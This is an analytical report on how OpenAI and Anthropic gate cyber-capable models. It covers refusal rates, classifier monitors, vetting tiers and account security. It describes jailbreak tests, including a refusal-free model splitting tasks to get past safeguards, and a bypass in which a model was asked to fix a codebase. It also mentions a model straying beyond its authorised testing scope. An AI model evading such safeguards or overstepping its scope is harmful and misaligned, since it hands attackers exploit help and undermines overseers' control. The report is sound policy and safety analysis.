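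OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. The model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could have combined to escape one of the engine's internal barriers. Google fixed the vulnerability after OpenAI reported it. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of a popular operating system that could lead to privilege escalation. OpenAI did not say what Sol would have found in the same code, but Irregular, a security company that tested Sol before its release, reported that Sol had discovered serious zero-days in a widely used database and a mobile operating system.

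One early customer, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete some tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He credited better reasoning and fewer refusals. OpenAI selected the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how typical his experience was. It does show why the two kinds of change are hard to separate in practice, since customers can't benefit from a model's skill at tasks it refuses to do.

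### Why the original judgement does not transfer

OpenAI judged the safeguards for GPT-5.6 sufficient based on evidence about a model that usually refuses dangerous requests, has a certain level of skill and serves the general public. GPT-5.6-Cyber differs in all three respects.

Refusals are the clearest case. OpenAI's monitors caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in its own deliberately difficult test. If they caught the same share of the requests in the completion test, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of the ones they missed, the variant would complete about 18% of the requests under the monitors used for the public, about twelve times as many as Sol does. The increase would come from the model, which no longer refuses most of what the monitors miss, and not from any change to the monitors. The real figure could be higher or lower, and OpenAI would have to retrain the activation classifiers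 for the variant before it could run the test.

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 assumes that repeated jailbreaks will require substantial resources from an attacker. This assumption is a poor fit for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because someone with an approved account rarely needs a jailbreak. OpenAI's long search for jailbreaks that work on Sol is therefore weak evidence of how hard the variant would be to misuse.

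The capability evidence is also weaker than the shared High rating suggests. OpenAI had ruled out Critical for Sol partly because of multi-day trials on hardened software, in which Sol found promising flaws but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgement in exploit development, such as in deciding which leads to pursue further and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. It then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on exploit development. According to OpenAI, the variant improved on some of the tasks it had trained for directly, but not by enough to reach Critical. The launch post gives that conclusion without the results of the equivalent trials, so outsiders could not tell in August how close the variant had come to the Critical threshold.

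OpenAI argues for broad access on the grounds that its models are better at fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That argument is also harder to make for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The extra training seems to have shifted the balance slightly towards exploitation, since the variant did better than Sol at building exploits on ExploitGym and worse at writing the reports that help people fix flaws. The evidence is mixed, though, because defenders use exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, and Sol still did better on ExploitBench.

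A change of users makes some warning signs less reliable. OpenAI treats repeated attempts to chain exploits as a sign that an ordinary account may be dangerous, but professional testers with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber chain exploits routinely. For their accounts, the pattern is much weaker evidence of misuse, so OpenAI has to look for other signs, such as attacks on systems that the customer has no permission to test.

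OpenAI therefore has to judge again whether the variant is too dangerous to release, this time with evidence about the variant itself, and it could well reach the same answer. How much it has to redo depends on the variant. Most of the capability results for GPT-5.5 were probably still a good guide to the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, but very little of the original evidence is reliable for GPT-5.6-Cyber without new tests.

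### Could the variant be the safer release?

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that a variant adds less risk than the public model. OpenAI suggested something similar in April when it wrote that "risk isn't defined by the model alone". A model that answers nearly everything may do little harm if almost no one with access intends harm.

As an invented example, suppose that ten million people use the public model and one in 10,000 is malicious. If each of those 1,000 people makes one dangerous request and the model completes 1.5% of them, 15 requests succeed. Suppose also that 5,000 people use the variant, and that one account in 1,000 is stolen or belongs to a malicious user. If each of those five accounts makes one dangerous request and the variant completes 95% of them, slightly fewer than five succeed. The variant is more permissive but produces about a third as many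 harmful answers as the public model. Attackers using the public model can also keep trying after a refusal, which would widen the difference.

These models may also add little to their customers' ability to do harm. The Hacker News (2026) named Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks among the companies with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Firms like these already employ people who can write exploits, and they have a lot to lose from misusing them. This argument is especially strong for the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

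The result is fairly sensitive to the numbers, though. In the example, if 16 of the 5,000 accounts were bad, the variant would produce more harmful answers than the public model. It would also do more total harm if each of its harmful answers did a little over three times as much damage, which is possible when OpenAI has trained it to build better exploits. Averages can also mislead when the worst outcomes matter most, as they do under the Preparedness Framework. A skilled attacker with one stolen account could do more damage than many minor abuses of the public model.

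The group of users may not stay small either. OpenAI expects access to broaden as it gets better at verifying users and monitoring misuse, and it plans to release more capable cyber models. Its partner programme, launched in June, lets security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into what they sell, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was expanding how members of Daybreak could use its models. Those companies' customers may then benefit from a model's work even though OpenAI hasn't vetted each of them.

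Counting malicious users also leaves out harm that no user intended. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which the model pursues something other than what its user wants. For example, a model working for an honest tester could attack a system outside the assigned job. OpenAI trained the next variant, GPT-6 Cyber, to stay within the scope that researchers set.

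The case for a limited release is still strong, particularly for a variant with little new capability. But it depends on who the customers are, how well they protect their accounts and how much of their work OpenAI can see. In April the company warned that it might limit access to its permissive models where it keeps no record of what customers do. Its evidence for releasing GPT-5.6 to the public cannot show whether a small group of approved customers will use a much more permissive model safely.

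## Can one model serve the public and specialists with different safeguards?

Anthropic gives the public and its approved customers the same model with different safeguards, rather than training a separate model for security specialists. The public version is Claude Fable, and the restricted version is Claude Mythos.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing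 safeguards sufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quoted Anthropic's Dianne Penn as saying the company now felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

Mythos 5 was slightly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so the model had not become safer in that respect. Anthropic changed its mind almost entirely because of the new safeguards.

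### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to turn a browser flaw into a working exploit. A probe, a type of activation classifier, checks the exchange for signs of offensive cyber work. Fable 5 answers if the probe finds none. Otherwise, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how blocked requests are handled. In Anthropic's apps, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may not provide the exploit either.

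This fallback reduces the risk only if Opus 4.8 is much less dangerous than the model behind Fable 5. Anthropic compared the two with the safeguards on Mythos 5 switched off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working exploits against Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's outer defences | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Share of exploit-building milestones reached on ExploitBench | 78% | 40% |
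| Known flaws reproduced on CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits but only a little better at reproducing known flaws. Handing a request to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the extra danger when the task is building an exploit, but very little when it is reproducing a known flaw.

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of the 300 allowed turns, so the model had done some work before they intervened. Anthropic reported in its launch post that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked answers outright, so the model probably spent those turns reading code and setting up tools. On this evidence, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than the weaker Opus 4.8, and published no separate cyber scores for it.

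### Anthropic's evidence for a general release

Anthropic's compliance framework has two levels of cyber risk, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one. Because of the model's test results, Anthropic still added the new safeguards, which it then tried to defeat.

For most of these tests, Anthropic used offensive tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

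In one test, a version of Opus 4.7 with its refusals removed tried to get other models to complete the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns per task and could break the task into pieces, go back a few steps after being blocked, or start again. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards.

Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. It had seen no successful jailbreaks of its live system on more complex and realistic tasks. But the 57% also matters for Fable 5, because its blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The safeguards are meant to keep attackers from using the newer model's extra skill, and attackers can still try to get help from the older one.

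Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. It reported in the launch post that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but most of that testing was in a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so a determined attacker might do better. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before the release.

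Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to detect and stop any successful attacks before anyone could use them at scale. To help with this, it began storing all traffic to these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously avoid storage.

The evidence on false positives, or harmless requests that the safeguards flag, is less complete. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes correct flags, and a session with ten fallbacks presumably counts once. In a separate test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the programming interface and 0.49% in the Claude app. But the test probably did not count it as a refusal when Opus 4.8 answered a request after a fallback. None of these figures shows what share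 of the flags were wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it flags something, if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
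| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, or about 9%, are correct. Catching every harmful request would hardly change this, because most flags come from the much larger group of harmless requests. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

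A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If the second model keeps 99% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the wrong ones, about 98 correct flags and 100 wrong ones remain. Anthropic's use of a probe followed by a language model makes sense for this reason, although the company has not published the error rates of the two stages.

False positives fall mostly on people who work in security. Suppose that harmless security requests make up 2% of all traffic, and that the classifier flags half of them and no other harmless requests. Its overall false-positive rate is then only about 1%. A marketing department would almost never have a request flagged, but a security team that used the model for security work in 80% of its requests would have 40% of them flagged. If each of the team's jobs took ten requests and the flags were independent, fewer than 1% of the jobs would finish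 without an interruption.

The flags would also be less useful for finding attackers. If only 1 in 100,000 of the team's requests were harmful, the system would produce about 40,000 flags for each harmful request it caught.

The security firm CovertSwarm made the same point about Anthropic's session figure in *Claude Fable 5*, writing that a 5% fallback rate would be nearly invisible to most office workers, but that for anyone doing security work "that 5% is the job". Many of those blocks are intentional. Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop dual-use work from the general public, including defenders, and recommended Opus 4.8 through its verification programme for such work.

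Fable 5 may be quite a good option for people who rarely trigger its classifiers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the realistic alternative was using Opus 4.8 all the time, not Mythos 5 without restrictions. He still wanted Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%. His argument is strong for these users, but Fable 5 adds little for a security team whose work mostly goes to Opus 4.8 anyway.

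### Silent changes and an export ban

The first major complaint was about answers that Anthropic altered without telling the user. At launch, Fable 5 had an extra safeguard against using it to build other advanced AI models. The safeguard made Fable 5 less effective on such requests, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than switching them to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

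The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model or refuse them, and to tell the user which it had done. Notifying users gives attackers more information about what triggers the safeguards, but without notice, ordinary users cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or from a safeguard.

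The next day, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

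*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the skills that set Mythos apart.

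Anthropic makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only material inside the margin, and Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category. That classification seems reasonable if other models can do the same work. But asking a model to fix a codebase is also an ordinary request from a defender, so it is hard to close such a gap without blocking legitimate work.

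Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Some users then complained that the model had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says an outside benchmarking group soon found that this was because a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, not because the model's weights had changed.

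### Narrower safeguards, from August to November

Biology users had even more reason to complain, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Tests had suggested that the model could significantly help a well-resourced group develop biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow list of dangerous topics was enough. On August 7 it replaced the classifier with one trained on more detailed rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or help a doctor with clinical work, but it still passed queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

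Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could now use Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them. The public still could not use it for penetration testing or to search compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Allowing people to find vulnerabilities but not write exploits fits the test results, in which Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differed much more in building exploits than in reproducing known flaws.

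Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the drop came from allowing work that the old rules prohibited, so the classifier had not necessarily become that much more accurate.

The remaining safeguards still measurably lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model. paddo noted that the safeguards caused this gap on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. They removed more than half of the model's lead over the weaker Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

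Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that the company had widened the safety margin again because the model was better at cyber tasks, while reducing unintended flags. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Anthropic also relaxed its 30-day data retention rule, which it had cited in June as part of its defence against new jailbreaks. It was building a system that would let business customers keep the data themselves while automated checks looked for misuse. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. These customers may well be low-risk, but one of the safeguards behind the original decision temporarily didn't apply to them.

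In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one underlying model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a cybersecurity or life-sciences programme. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 does not have Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) instead described Mythos's safeguards as more permissive than Fable's. This is probably more accurate, because what customers can do with Mythos depends on the field Anthropic has approved them for.

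### Lifting safeguards field by field

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. The Glasswing partners got a version with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic can do this because it uses different classifiers for different fields and can change one for a particular customer without changing the others.

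By September the biology plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program. Its members use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards meant for professional research, and Anthropic keeps all its other safeguards in place. A virologist can get help with work that Fable would pass to Opus. Someone who steals the virologist's account can't get help with exploits but can get the biology help, so Anthropic still has to vet and monitor these users.

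Giving the public and specialists different safeguards is much easier with classifiers than with separately trained variants. If the safeguards for each field can be on or off, two fields give four combinations and five fields give 32. A developer using classifiers can offer any of these by changing settings around one model, but would have to train and test a new variant for each combination if the restrictions were in the weights.

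Anthropic also offers some of the restricted capabilities through a narrower product. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. They benefit from the model's skill but cannot give it arbitrary instructions.

### What fails if the classifier fails

The drawback of sharing one model is that the developer cannot train it to refuse much of the work that specialists need, because any refusal trained into the weights would normally affect Mythos as well as Fable. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the classifiers to keep dangerous cyber help from the public. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for them could get roughly the same help as a Glasswing partner, at least until Anthropic notices.

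OpenAI's public models have more protection of this kind. An attacker who defeats GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers must still get past the model's own refusals, and would then be using a model without the extra training given to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The advantage may be smaller against a skilled attacker, since Sol built exploits when the task looked like research.

Both companies have to stop criminals from taking over approved accounts, but they have different sets of weights to protect. OpenAI must secure the weights of its cyber variants as well as those of its public models. Anthropic has only one set for each pair of models, but anyone who stole it would have Mythos, because the classifiers are not part of the weights. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state might have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for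 instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

Anthropic's design makes capabilities easier to test. The company tests Mythos without safeguards, and the results also apply to Fable because the two models have identical weights. OpenAI has to test each retrained variant again. Anthropic can also repair a classifier without retraining the main model, as it did in less than three weeks in June.

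But a problem with the public safeguards can also affect the specialists. The Amazon researchers had bypassed protections on Fable 5, yet the government's order covered both models, and the defenders using Mythos 5 lost access for at least two weeks. A government could also suspend a separately trained variant, but it would have less reason to if the public model could not do the same work.

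## Can vetting users make up for fewer refusals?

OpenAI's cyber variants and Anthropic's Mythos refuse less than the public models, so the companies need to keep them from people who would misuse them. Both companies use trusted access, in which security professionals prove who they are, describe their work and accept conditions in return for looser safeguards. OpenAI says its programme, Daybreak, covers thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations.

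### From application to first use

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company's security team can apply for access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The company submits a form, and an identity-verification service called Persona checks the business. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether the company qualifies for the Daybreak Blue tier (ordinary defensive work), the Daybreak Red tier (riskier work such as penetration testing), or both. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

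After approval, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through a ChatGPT login must also turn on a switch before making a request. OpenAI suggests checking the setup by asking for an exploit for the React flaw, the same request it used in May to show how answers differ between access levels.

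The team may work only on systems that the company owns or has explicit permission to test. Applicants must accept a policy that bans dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allows. They also make formal legal statements that they meet the programme's conditions.

Other rules protect the accounts. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a criminal cannot get in just by tricking someone into typing a password. Organisations with Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, which routes every login through their own identity system. By default, software can connect to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

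Both companies monitor approved users, but they can't monitor customers in the usual way if they don't store those customers' requests. OpenAI generally requires these customers to set up a separate arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before their software can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it keep their data, unless it has already exempted them from data retention for Fable or Mythos.

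Oddly, this exception means that, for now, the only customers who can join through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, are those with an exemption, whose conversations Anthropic does not keep. Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review conversations flagged by its automated checks, and Bedrock does not support this.

### What each tier allows

Anthropic introduced its current tiers on October 6, when it merged Project Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's public models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". The table compares the main options at the two companies.

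| Tier | Who qualifies | What the developer loosens | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI default | Anyone | Nothing | Exploit chains and large-scale automated searches for flaws |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Limits on malware analysis, incident response and checking of patches, on some general-purpose models | Requests the model itself refuses, such as attacks on live systems |
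| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Limits on advanced security testing and vulnerability research, including on specialised variants | Some high-risk requests |
| Anthropic default | Anyone | Nothing | Most cyber work beyond finding and fixing flaws in source code |
| Defense Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Limits on malware analysis, incident response and validation of flaws | Penetration testing and exploit development |
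| Red Team Access | Organisations with proof of testing work, up to 75 users | Limits on authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Tests of critical infrastructure and the most severe techniques |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users | Limits on tests of systems such as power grids | Activities that Anthropic bans in every tier |

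Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, lists the activities banned in every tier. They include extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), election interference, and the mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic's biology safeguards also stay in place for every member.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat critical infrastructure differently. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reported that OpenAI was giving defenders of critical infrastructure their own Daybreak Red group. Anthropic says its lowest tier, Defense Access, suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and it reserves Specialized Access for those who need to attack such systems in authorised tests.

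OpenAI also relaxes safeguards less for Blue users on its more capable models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation also has Red approval. On the GPT-6.2 models, the request itself must use Red. OpenAI seems to regard its basic checks as sufficient for older models but not for its most capable ones. As a result, an independent researcher, who can normally get only Blue, has to choose between a newer model and a more permissive one.

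Anthropic has gone further in opening its strongest model to individuals. In April it gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Six months later, independent researchers who look for software flaws could apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.1 with a photo ID, a description of their work and a paid subscription. Anthropic now aims to decide these applications within two days. It can decide faster at this level because Defense Access keeps most of the restrictions on offensive work.

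### Does a verified identity predict acceptable use?

An identity check discourages people who need to stay anonymous and makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. But it does not show what a user intends to do, or whether they have permission to test a particular system.

Professional history is better evidence. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a flaw, or membership of a recognised association of security teams, none of which a criminal could easily acquire in a few days. A company's own testing team must provide proof of its security programme and either certificates, public research or an edited test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not check every approval itself, and someone prepared to break the law could give a false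 confirmation.

Vetting is also harder because a more permissive model attracts people who want to misuse it. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and one in 200 is malicious. If the checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones, five malicious applicants and 8,955 honest ones get in, or about one malicious user in 1,800. If one in 10,000 members of the public were malicious, the vetted group would have a higher proportion of malicious users than the public, even though the checks worked well. It would still contain far fewer malicious users in total.

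These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far better. In their programme guides, the companies do not report how many applicants they reject or how many approved accounts they have caught misusing a model. Such figures would help test the assumption that vetted users behave acceptably, but few detected cases could mean either that these users are honest or that the monitoring misses misuse.

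Vetting is therefore easier to justify as a way to limit how many people have access than as a way to predict their intentions. Limiting access is enough to make up for removing some refusals, particularly in the defensive tiers, where a single bad user can do less damage.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker can bypass vetting by taking over a vetted user's account. Hardware keys protect the login, but Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that an attacker could steal a logged-in session if users don't need the key for every request. It also warns that the keys make automated work awkward, because a person has to log in by hand at least once.

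Developers can reduce this risk by making stolen credentials less useful. Members of Defense Access may use API keys, the codes that let their software connect to Claude, only if the keys expire within seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will stop allowing these keys for this tier and require a login method that resists phishing. With OpenAI's approved networks, a stolen GPT-6 Cyber credential will not normally work from an attacker's own computer. Neither company's measures would stop an attacker who already controlled a computer inside the customer's network, so the customer's own security still matters a great deal.

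Insiders are a harder problem because they have legitimate access. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying, but an administrator can then add other employees. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse the model in a given year, an organisation with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one case that year. The chance would be about 7% with 75 users and over 99% with 5,000.

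Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users make sense for this reason. Only members of the testing team named in the application can use the two higher tiers, and their employer must run background checks on them and control the devices they use. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. Defense Access has no default limit, but its users can do less damage.

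These controls lower the risk without removing it. Background checks find only past offences, so the developer still needs to block some activities even for people it trusts.

### Access through other companies

Many defenders get AI tools from a security vendor rather than directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the vendor has access to a permissive model and lets customers type their own instructions, customers the developer has never vetted can use the model almost as if they had been approved.

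OpenAI prohibits ordinary Daybreak members from passing access to their customers. Even in its partner programme, vendors' direct access does not automatically extend to their customers, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

Anthropic limits what vendors can offer according to how much control the customer has over Claude. In a managed service, the vendor's staff operate Claude and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed, such as a list of flaws. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Vendors can apply to offer either, although constrained products are limited to Defense Access and require data retention. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

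This is a fairly good answer, because a customer who receives a reviewed report cannot use the model to improvise an attack. But the vendor still has to check that the customer owns the system it wants tested. Even before AI, a criminal could hire an honest firm to find flaws in someone else's system, and a model that makes such tests cheaper would make these checks more important.

### Defenders left out

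Small firms are less likely than large ones to have the necessary paperwork. A testing firm without an accreditation can still qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. A skilled researcher working alone cannot get Red Team Access and can get Daybreak Red only in rare cases.

Both companies have responded partly by subsidising access. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber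 Defense* (2026). Credits help a water company that cannot afford the model, but they don't give access to a researcher whom the rules exclude.

Foreign defenders face additional obstacles. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government.

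These concerns are reasonable, since a government could force a local company to share what it has. Still, Anthropic has not limited access to Americans. The 150 or so participants it added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. But ten days later the US government suspended Mythos, which showed how quickly a foreign hospital or power company could lose a tool it depended on, a risk that attackers using open-weight models do not face.

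### Who decides who may defend themselves?

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. A private developer can therefore decide whether a security team gets the same help as that team's competitors.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio says that Hugging Face's responders were unable to use frontier models during the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Goller thought Daybreak Blue would fix this problem. It may do so for organisations that apply in advance, but even a two-day review could be too slow for one already under attack.

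Developers can reply that somebody has to make these decisions, and that giving everyone the same access would also help criminals. OpenAI says it does not want defensive capabilities concentrated in a few hands, and publishing criteria makes its decisions less arbitrary than choosing partners privately. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large-scale security work of this kind. Such a body could also handle vetting and appeals, although Anthropic did not specifically propose that. Joint review with the US government gives the company less control over the decision, but may not reassure defenders in other countries.

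### Flaws found and flaws fixed

These risks and inconveniences are worth accepting only if vetted users do something useful with the models. One benefit is that they can do their jobs. Liu wrote in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* that OpenAI's models had blocked his security work until he enrolled. Both companies warn, however, that members may still have legitimate requests refused.

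Vetted users have also found many flaws. By June 2026, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the total at more than 100,000 in October, apparently counting flaws of every severity.

Some evidence suggests that software companies are fixing more flaws as a result. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the project as a success, and these companies also use other tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from Mythos.

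The record is much worse in Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks flaws that it has reported or plans to report to the people who maintain the software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm's researcher Patrick Garrity, analysed the ledger as it stood on November 2. Anthropic reported 37,966 findings in total but had listed only 7,349 of them publicly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave Garrity's breakdown of the public entries:

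| Status | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Only about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, excluding duplicates and withdrawals, were marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, the total number of findings rose by almost 12,000, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

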